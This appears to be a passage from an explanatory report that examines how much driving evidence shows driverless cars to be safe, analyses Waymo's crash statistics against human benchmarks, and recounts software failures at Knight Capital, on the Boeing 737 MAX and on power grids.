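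An update can introduce a fault as well as remove one, so companies often install it in a few cars first. Thirty cars driving 150 miles a day cover 31,500 miles in a week. If the new software makes a serious error every 10,000 miles on average, the company has a 96 per cent chance of seeing one that week. If the error appears only once in a million miles, the chance is about 3 per cent, and the whole fleet will probably have the update before anyone sees the problem.

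### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, and its true rate is *r* deaths per mile. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

If a fleet drives a distance *n* without a death, statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper limit on its death rate. A fleet with a higher rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without a death.

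In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to American roads, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives an *n* of about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

The rule also shows how little a few lucky escapes prove. None of the 12 school-bus passes cited before Waymo's recall ended in a collision. If they were a fair sample, the upper limit on the chance of a collision would be 22 per cent per pass. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 25 per cent, because it is slightly too high for small numbers.)

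The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths during the test. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, while a fleet ten times as safe would have about a 75 per cent chance.

It takes much more driving to measure a rate precisely or to show an improvement. Kalra and Paddock calculated these distances, all at 95 per cent confidence:

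| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| With no failures, a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

A fleet driving 208 million miles a year would cover the 161 million miles needed for injuries in about nine months, but would take more than 50 years to cover the 11 billion needed for deaths. A large driverless fleet can therefore provide useful evidence about injuries long before it provides much about deaths.

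*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper published by the engineering body SAE, objects that such estimates rely on the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula, and it matters little for a 20 per cent improvement, because that calculation involves dozens of deaths. It does matter for large improvements. For a fleet 80 per cent safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's simplest significance formula gives 78 million miles. That must be too low, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million for the same confidence.

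All these calculations also assume that the car and its use stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), notes that the inference requires "invariance in a system and the way it is used". A driverless fleet meets neither condition for long, because its company changes the software and sends the cars to new cities.

On the strictest view, the mile count restarts with every software release. A company that drives 4 million miles a week and updates its software every six weeks would collect 24 million miles on each version. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate. By that standard, the company could never show that its cars were as safe as human drivers.

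Miles driven on the old software are still some evidence about the new version, because most of the software usually stays the same. But engineers can't just add the old miles to the new ones. The feature behind Waymo's school-bus fault caused no such trouble until a release changed another part of the software. The earlier miles, though good evidence about the old combination of parts, were weak evidence about the new one. How much weight old miles deserve depends on what changed and how well the company tested the parts together.

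### Targets for designers

Test driving can't show in advance that a car meets a very low failure rate, so engineers also set targets for its design. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, they first identify the hazards that a malfunction could create. They rate the severity of each hazard from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). They rate exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, from E1 to E4. They rate controllability from C1, where almost any driver could avoid the harm, to C3, where many could not.

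The standard combines the ratings in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest Automotive Safety Integrity Level. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 mean C, B and A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality control.

A fault that stops a car from braking for pedestrians in a city could kill someone (S3), and the car spends much of its time near pedestrians (E4). If an attentive driver could usually brake in time, engineers might rate the fault C2, for a total of 9 and level C. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel, so the same fault would normally rate C3, for a total of 10 and level D. At level D, the standard's target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours.

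Exposure and controllability together estimate the chance, in the risk formula, that an error causes harm. The higher that chance and the severity are, the lower the error rate has to be. But ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while other standards cover functional insufficiencies (such as the one in Uber's software) and software that learns.

IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, states its targets directly as failure rates. For a system that works continuously, it has four Safety Integrity Levels:

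| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At most one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | 100,000 hours |
| 2 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 | 1 million hours |
| 3 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 10 million hours |
| 4 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 | 100 million hours |

At 25 mph, one failure in 100 million hours is one in 2.5 billion miles. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 cars would have to run day and night for more than 11 years without a failure to demonstrate that rate. Engineers instead calculate hardware failure rates from data on the components. That doesn't work for software, because it fails whenever certain conditions arise rather than by wearing out. The standard therefore prescribes methods for designing, reviewing and testing software.

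Engineers often meet a strict target by adding a backup, but common-cause failures make backups less effective. If two braking computers each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing when needed, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. If 1 per cent of each computer's failures come from a cause that disables both, that chance rises about a hundredfold, to 1 in a million. Two computers running identical software may share far more than 1 per cent of their failures.

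## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Almost every driver wants to get home without hurting anyone, yet about a hundred people a day die on American roads. NHTSA counted 39,254 deaths in 2024, or 1.19 for every 100 million miles driven (*Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024*, 2026). It estimates that 36,640 people died in 2025, a rate of 1.10 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). Its latest estimate is 16,750 deaths from January to June 2026, a rate of 1.02 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*).

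Many road deaths involve drinking, speeding, distraction or fatigue. In 2024, 11,904 people died in crashes in which a driver had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 per cent, and 11,288 died in crashes that involved speeding. The two groups overlap. NHTSA reports that deaths in crashes affected by distraction fell by 75, or 2.3 per cent, which implies a total of about 3,200. Fatigue is harder to count because it doesn't show up in a blood test. Smart Cities Dive describes a statistical model that attributes 6,326 deaths in 2023 to drowsy driving, ten times the number in the raw federal data.

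Caring about people is different from driving safely. A father who loves his children can still fall asleep at the wheel. A driverless car doesn't care about people, but it also doesn't drink, get tired or look at a phone. It makes other mistakes, such as driving past stopped school buses, and only crash records can show whether these hurt more people than human drivers' mistakes do.

### Waymo's record

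Waymo has published the largest such record. Its newest figures cover 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences:

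| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% |

The largest improvement is at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. The improvement is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car that constantly monitors the road can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but it can't do much to stop an inattentive driver from hitting it from behind.

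*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, but crashes per mile fell and most were minor.

### How Waymo calculates the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the places where it operates. It leaves out motorways and counts only passenger vehicles. Because crash rates differ within a city, it gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most.

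It also counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that also has one crash in 100 miles is as crash-prone as they are, but it would look twice as bad compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. The average police-recorded crash in the US involves about 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet with a human rate that counts crashes would make the fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

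Human drivers don't report every crash, whereas federal rules require Waymo to report even minor ones. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police figure for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47 per cent. Without this correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 74 per cent below the benchmark instead of 82 per cent. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to serious injuries or airbag crashes.

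When counting its own crashes, Waymo leaves out those in which nothing touched its car and those in which its car was legally parked. This is fair because police records treat human drivers' vehicles the same way. But if a Waymo brakes oddly and two other cars hit each other, the crash doesn't count against Waymo. The statistics also omit the 40-minute delay that Waymo's cars caused an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut.

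### What other researchers have found

The method has been peer reviewed. In 2025 *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a study by Waymo's researchers that covered 56.7 million driverless miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo reports that the study found 92 per cent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer with injured cyclists and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at junctions. There were also 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The 2026 figures use the same method over almost five times the distance, and the results are about the same or better.

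Reviewers can check whether a company's study uses a sound method, but the researchers still work for the company. Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence, because other people normally file them against the party they hold responsible. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of such claims. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers would have generated, and no injury claims. The second, over 25 million miles, found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims.

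The second study also compared Waymo with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so Waymo's advantage can't come mainly from driving newer cars with better brakes and crash protection. However, the studies rely on claims, which show only who sought money from whom, and Waymo did part of the work itself.

The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 crash reports that operators filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and incidents with a human driving, which left 736 crashes. They then read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried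 no expensive sensors or company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159.

Of those crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent lower). Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40 per cent less often, which fits the pattern in Waymo's own data.

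The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what police record may explain the San Francisco result. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher, but that figure depends on two crashes. The study also found no improvement in crashes involving cyclists, but that finding is based on three crashes. Waymo's later data on injured cyclists are better evidence because they cover far more riding and driving.

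Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's mileage figures because nobody else has them. Their judgements about the reports were subjective, but were at least consistent with police involvement, which occurred in 68 per cent of the crashes they had marked "yes" and 16 per cent of those they had marked "no".

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes raises their figure only to 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects geography, because their figure covers the whole urban area and Waymo's is weighted towards the dense streets where its cars drive. In Phoenix, the correction explains the entire difference between their figure of 1.33 and Waymo's 1.95.

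The choice of benchmark seems to change the size of Waymo's advantage without removing it. Waymo's San Francisco benchmark may be too generous, but a deliberately harsh test still favours Waymo. Counting every injury in its newest data, however slight, gives a rate of 0.67 per million miles, 55 per cent lower than the uncorrected IIHS rate of 1.49 for human drivers. This comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and a slightly different set of cities.

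### Objections to the comparison

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo replies that the law requires it to report its crashes to NHTSA, and that it publishes the files behind its figures so anyone can repeat the analysis. In Waymo's *From the road* (2026), Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan says the consistency of the results across cities strengthens the conclusions. Her comment appears on Waymo's own blog, but the IIHS study reached a similar conclusion in a different way.

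The 95 per cent reduction is imprecise because it is based on about three serious crashes. If chance alone determines how many occur, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Against 58 expected crashes, the true reduction could be from 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo also needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and it marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one. A few misclassified cases would change the percentage by several points, but only dozens would eliminate the difference.

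The numbers for single cities are much weaker evidence. In June 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had had no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 on average. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30 per cent chance of having none.

Waymo's cars also drive on a favourable selection of roads. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. None of Waymo's five cities gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out motorways. The human figures come from the same cities and mostly the same weather, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how the cars would do in a Minnesota winter. Even within these cities, the match is imperfect. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human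 drivers' crashes, and nobody has the mileage data needed to adjust for that difference.

Driverless cars may cause fewer injuries partly because some travel with nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a car with no occupants, and 81 per cent of those caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of the crashes with people on board. Waymo answers that its count includes pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car. Airbag crashes have fallen by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes, so empty cars can't explain most of the improvement.

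Empty driving matters more when safety is compared per trip rather than per mile. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars in California drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. If that applied everywhere, a five-mile ride would take about ten miles of driving, including the trip to the pickup. A car with 18 per cent of the human injury rate per mile would then cause 36 per cent (2 × 0.18) as many injury crashes as passengers would have had driving themselves, a reduction of 64 per cent per trip.

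This affects Waymo's September 2026 claim that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The number is based on the assumption that humans would otherwise have driven all 271 million miles. If passengers would have driven themselves only half that distance, they would have had about 512 injury crashes, about 330 more than Waymo's 183. The figure of 841 is closer to the truth for rides that replace a human-driven taxi, because those taxis also travel empty between customers. A ride that replaces a bus journey may add risk.

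Finally, the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or racing. Teoh and colleagues write that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe". Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be measured directly, but national figures allow a rough estimate. Drink is involved in 30 per cent of road deaths and speeding in 29 per cent. If the same shares applied to serious crashes in Waymo's cities, and no crash involved both, removing these crashes would reduce the expected 58 to about 24. Waymo's three would still be 87 per cent lower.

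### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It has driven close to 275 million miles, but that distance would show a death rate no higher than the national one only if nobody had died.

At least two people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. Police arrested the driver. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe died after he ran into the back of a Waymo and was hit by another vehicle, which left the scene. Neither death appears to have resulted from a driving error by the Waymo. Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018 is a different kind of case, because the Uber test car that hit her had an operator whose job was to prevent the crash.

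The IIHS study found no fatal crashes among driverless or supervised test cars from July 2021 to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the areas it studied were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have about 1.1 over the 50 million miles Waymo's cars drove. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, there would be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no fatal crashes over that distance, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

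At the same rate, human drivers would have about six such crashes over 271 million miles. Even if Waymo had only the two known crashes, a fleet with the human rate would have a 6 per cent chance of two or fewer, so the difference just misses the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance. Both the Waymo and human counts include crashes that other drivers caused, so they measure involvement rather than blame.

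Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The first result isn't surprising, since a car that obeys the speed limit and stays in its lane won't start the crash that a speeding driver started. The second is more informative, but reconstructions of human crashes can't show whether the software would cause fatal crashes of a kind that human drivers don't.

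### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact. The company estimated an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

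That human driver is a model, which Waymo calls "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", meaning a sober driver who is already looking at the place where the danger appears. The modeled driver is much better than the average driver. The reduction in harm is also large, because a car moving at 14 mph has more than five times as much kinetic energy as it does at 6 mph.

The difference comes from a short delay in braking. With firm braking of 8 m/s², a car slows from 17 to 6 mph in about 3.2 metres and from 17 to 14 mph in about 1.2 metres. The modelled human therefore starts braking 2 metres later, or about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. A machine that monitors every direction at once could plausibly have an advantage of that size.

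The model, however, assumes that the human driver would also have been going 17 mph, and a careful person might have been driving more slowly. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time. A driver with the model's slower reactions who approached at 12 mph would have stopped or nearly stopped before reaching the child, if the child had appeared at the same distance. The Waymo therefore did better than an attentive driver would have at 17 mph, but worse than one who had slowed to 12 mph in case children were hidden behind parked cars.

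Nobody knows how many human drivers would have slowed down. This collision raises a good question about the speed that Waymo's software chooses near schools, but it can't establish whether the fleet is safer than human drivers, because the same software may have prevented other collisions that nobody recorded. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. That is a fair criticism of public debate, but investigators still need to examine individual crashes, which can reveal faults that need fixing.

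### Other companies

The results for Waymo are results about one company's cars. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, since other operators publish no mileage or very little, and American law doesn't require them to. For the others, they could only describe the crashes:

| | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in the study | 488 | 141 | 53 |
| Serious enough that a person might call the police | 89 | 50 | 10 |
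| Share of the company's crashes | 18% | 35% | 19% |

These figures include test cars with a human supervisor. A larger share of Cruise's crashes were serious enough to report, and the researchers judged that its driverless cars were the likely or possible main cause of 22 per cent of their reportable crashes, compared with 16 per cent for Waymo. This doesn't prove that Cruise crashed more often, because a company with few minor crashes can have a high share of serious ones. Zoox, which Amazon owns, might have a better crash rate than Waymo or a much worse one, depending on how far its cars drove.

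Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, six months after the IIHS data end. At first, an employee in the passenger seat could stop the car, so those early miles tested the software and the supervisor together. Tesla's record with driver assistance doesn't show how the software performs alone either, because a human supervises those cars. A fair comparison would need Tesla's crashes and mileage with nobody supervising from inside the car, and crash descriptions detailed enough to classify. Nearly all the descriptions in NHTSA's database had some text blacked out, and operators had blacked out some of them entirely.

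A small company could show that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers without driving as many miles as Waymo. Waymo puts the human rate in Austin at 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet that drove about 920,000 miles there without an injury crash would show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower. The main obstacle to comparing injury rates is therefore that companies don't publish the data. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require monthly mileage reports for each location, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately.

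Chinese services such as Baidu's Apollo Go are even harder to compare with human drivers. NHTSA's reporting rules don't apply to crashes in China, and a Chinese fleet would need a benchmark from Chinese streets, where traffic and crash reporting differ. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix, so an American figure would make little sense for Wuhan. The mass stoppage in Wuhan shows that Apollo Go's cars can fail together, but not whether they injure more or fewer people per mile than local drivers do.

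### Harm from a safer machine

Waymo's driverless cars, which have no concern for people, were involved in about 183 injury crashes in 271 million miles. Human drivers, nearly all of whom care about other people, would probably have had several times as many over the same distance. A system without such concern can therefore cause serious harm and still reduce the total. The fact that it can cause harm is no reason to expect roads to become more dangerous when it replaces human drivers.

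Even if driverless cars reduce injuries on average, they may hurt different people. A driverless car may spare many victims of drunk drivers but injure someone an ordinary sober driver would have seen, as Uber's test car did. Fewer injuries overall would be little comfort to that person's family and wouldn't excuse a company for leaving a known fault in its software.

The lack of human-like goals doesn't explain Waymo's results either, since Cruise's cars also lacked them and one dragged a woman along the road. Companies differ in how they design, test and supervise their cars and in how quickly they correct mistakes, so a city that admitted a new operator because of Waymo's 82 per cent figure would be relying on another company's record.

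## What has happened in trading, aviation, medicine and power grids?

Computers have routed share orders and adjusted the controls of airliners for decades, and official investigators have reconstructed some of the worst failures in detail. The software in these older cases followed fixed rules that programmers wrote, so the cases are a poor guide to how often a system that learned from data will fail. They show, however, how a machine without motives can lose large sums of money or crash an aircraft.

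### Knight Capital, August 2012

In 2014, Gary Marcus recalled a company's sudden loss. The company was probably Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes without any customer having asked for the trades, which cost the company more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

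The program, SMARS, followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. It took a customer's order and split it into smaller ones, which it sent to stock exchanges. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the program buys 100 at a time, it has to count the shares it has bought, or it won't stop after the tenth purchase. Knight lost this safeguard through a series of small changes:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
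2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg, which would no longer have stopped by itself.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg, which Knight intended to delete at the same time.
4. In late July a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work.
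5. On 1 August orders arrived with the setting at "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly, and the eighth ran Power Peg.

Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. The trades involved 397 million shares, an average of about 100 per trade and nearly 1.9 million per customer order. The main error was that SMARS, the program sending the orders, did not stop when the customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.

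Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. From 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to any system that could stop new orders. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but it held shares from several sources, and they couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted ones had come from.

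The engineers then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which let the setting switch on Power Peg there too. Undoing a recent update is a sensible first response to a sudden fault, but here the danger came from the old code. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and SMARS kept trading while the engineers looked for the cause.

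Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of others short. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some other traders lost money and some gained. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, the first under a rule on brokers' access to markets, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

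The SEC's view was that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the episode. Knight also had a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were new Boeing 737 MAXs. On each plane, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

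MCAS also followed a fixed rule. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, because a wing stalls and loses lift if that angle is too large. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original rule, which comes to this:

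- If the autopilot is off, the flaps are in and the measured angle is above a threshold, tilt the stabiliser to lower the nose.
- If the pilots reverse this with their trim switches and the measured angle is still too high, wait five seconds and do it again.
- When the measured angle falls below the threshold, return the stabiliser to where it was.

When the sensor works, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle, so MCAS stops. If the sensor is stuck on a high reading, the reading doesn't change as the nose drops, and MCAS lowers the nose again and again. The 737 MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

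On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout. MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds, the pilots raised it, and MCAS lowered it again. MCAS then stopped for almost two minutes while the flaps were extended. After that, it lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered nearly every push, but not all of the last few.

The same aircraft had developed the same fault the day before, but a different crew landed it safely. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, an off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem. The crew then used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor and adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. The captain reported several warnings to the maintenance staff but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know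 how the problem had been handled.

The Ethiopian plane's left sensor had jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The crew also seem to have used the switches, but MCAS had already set the stabiliser to push the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The data suggest that power to the stabiliser was on again about half a minute before the crash. The pilots briefly raised the nose with the electric trim, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down for the last time.

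Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the stabiliser's movement and correct it. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate a false sensor reading. On the real flights, the false reading also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude alerts. The three crews had to find the cause among these warnings, and the NTSB found that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, said that its report examined the gap between the assumed and actual responses and did not judge the pilots' actions (NTSB's announcement of the findings).

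Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond to such a failure within four seconds. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and had no legal duty to. The House Transportation Committee also found that Boeing had concealed MCAS from pilots, and that an alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the fleet. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

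The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, and it is harsh about both Boeing and the FAA. Indonesia's investigators identified a wider range of causes. Their 89 findings did not single out one cause, and included a misaligned sensor and shortcomings in pilots' reporting and training (Bellamy, 2019). Better maintenance or a luckier crew might have saved the Lion Air flight. But the design relied on people to keep one bad sensor from causing a crash, when comparing the two sensors could have done this automatically. If MCAS had stayed off whenever the readings differed by more than 10 degrees, for example, it would not have activated on either flight. Boeing's redesigned version compares them.

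### Perrow and Leveson on accidents in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are prone to disaster because of how their parts fit together. He asked how tightly coupled the parts are and whether they can affect each other in ways that nobody expects or can easily see, which he called interactive complexity. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can step in.

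A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can postpone a lecture if the lecturer is ill. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought such systems would occasionally have serious accidents however careful their operators were. Other researchers replied that air traffic control and aircraft carriers also fit his description but have very few serious accidents. Perrow's theory therefore seems better at explaining why failures are hard to stop than at predicting how often they occur. At Knight, old code interacted with a new setting in a way nobody had foreseen, and at 1,500 trades a second there was no time to work out what was happening.

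In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a control problem. She describes a controller, which may be a person or a program, that sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands based on a model of the process's state. If the model is wrong, the controller can give a dangerous command while working exactly as specified. It may also fail to give a needed command, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long.

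Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. The software probably registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still high above the ground. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had overlooked how one would affect the other.

SMARS sent commands for too long because it received no feedback about completed orders. MCAS gave a dangerous command because its measure of the aircraft's angle was wrong. Each case involved a faulty part (a server with old code or a bad sensor), but replacing the part would have left the weak design in place for the next fault. Leveson applies the same analysis to managers and regulators, who also need feedback. The FAA was supposed to control the risk from MCAS, but it never received Boeing's simulator result.

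### Power grids and industrial plant

Supply on an electricity grid has to match demand from second to second. Automatic devices disconnect a power line or generator within a fraction of a second if its current, voltage or frequency goes outside set limits. Each device follows fixed rules to protect its own piece of equipment. In Spain on 28 April 2025, high voltage caused some generators to disconnect, which pushed the voltage higher and caused others to disconnect. Within seconds, most of Spain and Portugal had no power.

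Software can also contribute to a blackout by failing to alert operators to a problem. On 14 August 2003, a programming bug silenced the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room. The operators didn't realise for more than an hour that they were losing power lines, and the blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The alarm software was conventional code and didn't control the grid, but its failure took away the operators' chance to intervene.

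Grid companies use machine learning mainly to inform decisions. It forecasts demand, wind and sunshine, and flags equipment that is likely to fail. People and conventional control systems operate the switches, so the usual harm from a bad forecast is the cost of buying reserve power at short notice.

Some learned systems control industrial equipment directly. Google announced in 2018 that a learned system was running the cooling in several of its data centres. The system chose new settings every five minutes, a conventional control system checked them against safe limits, and staff could take over at any time. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that a learned system had controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. These are the companies' own accounts of successful projects, and a month without trouble on one column is weak evidence about rare failures.

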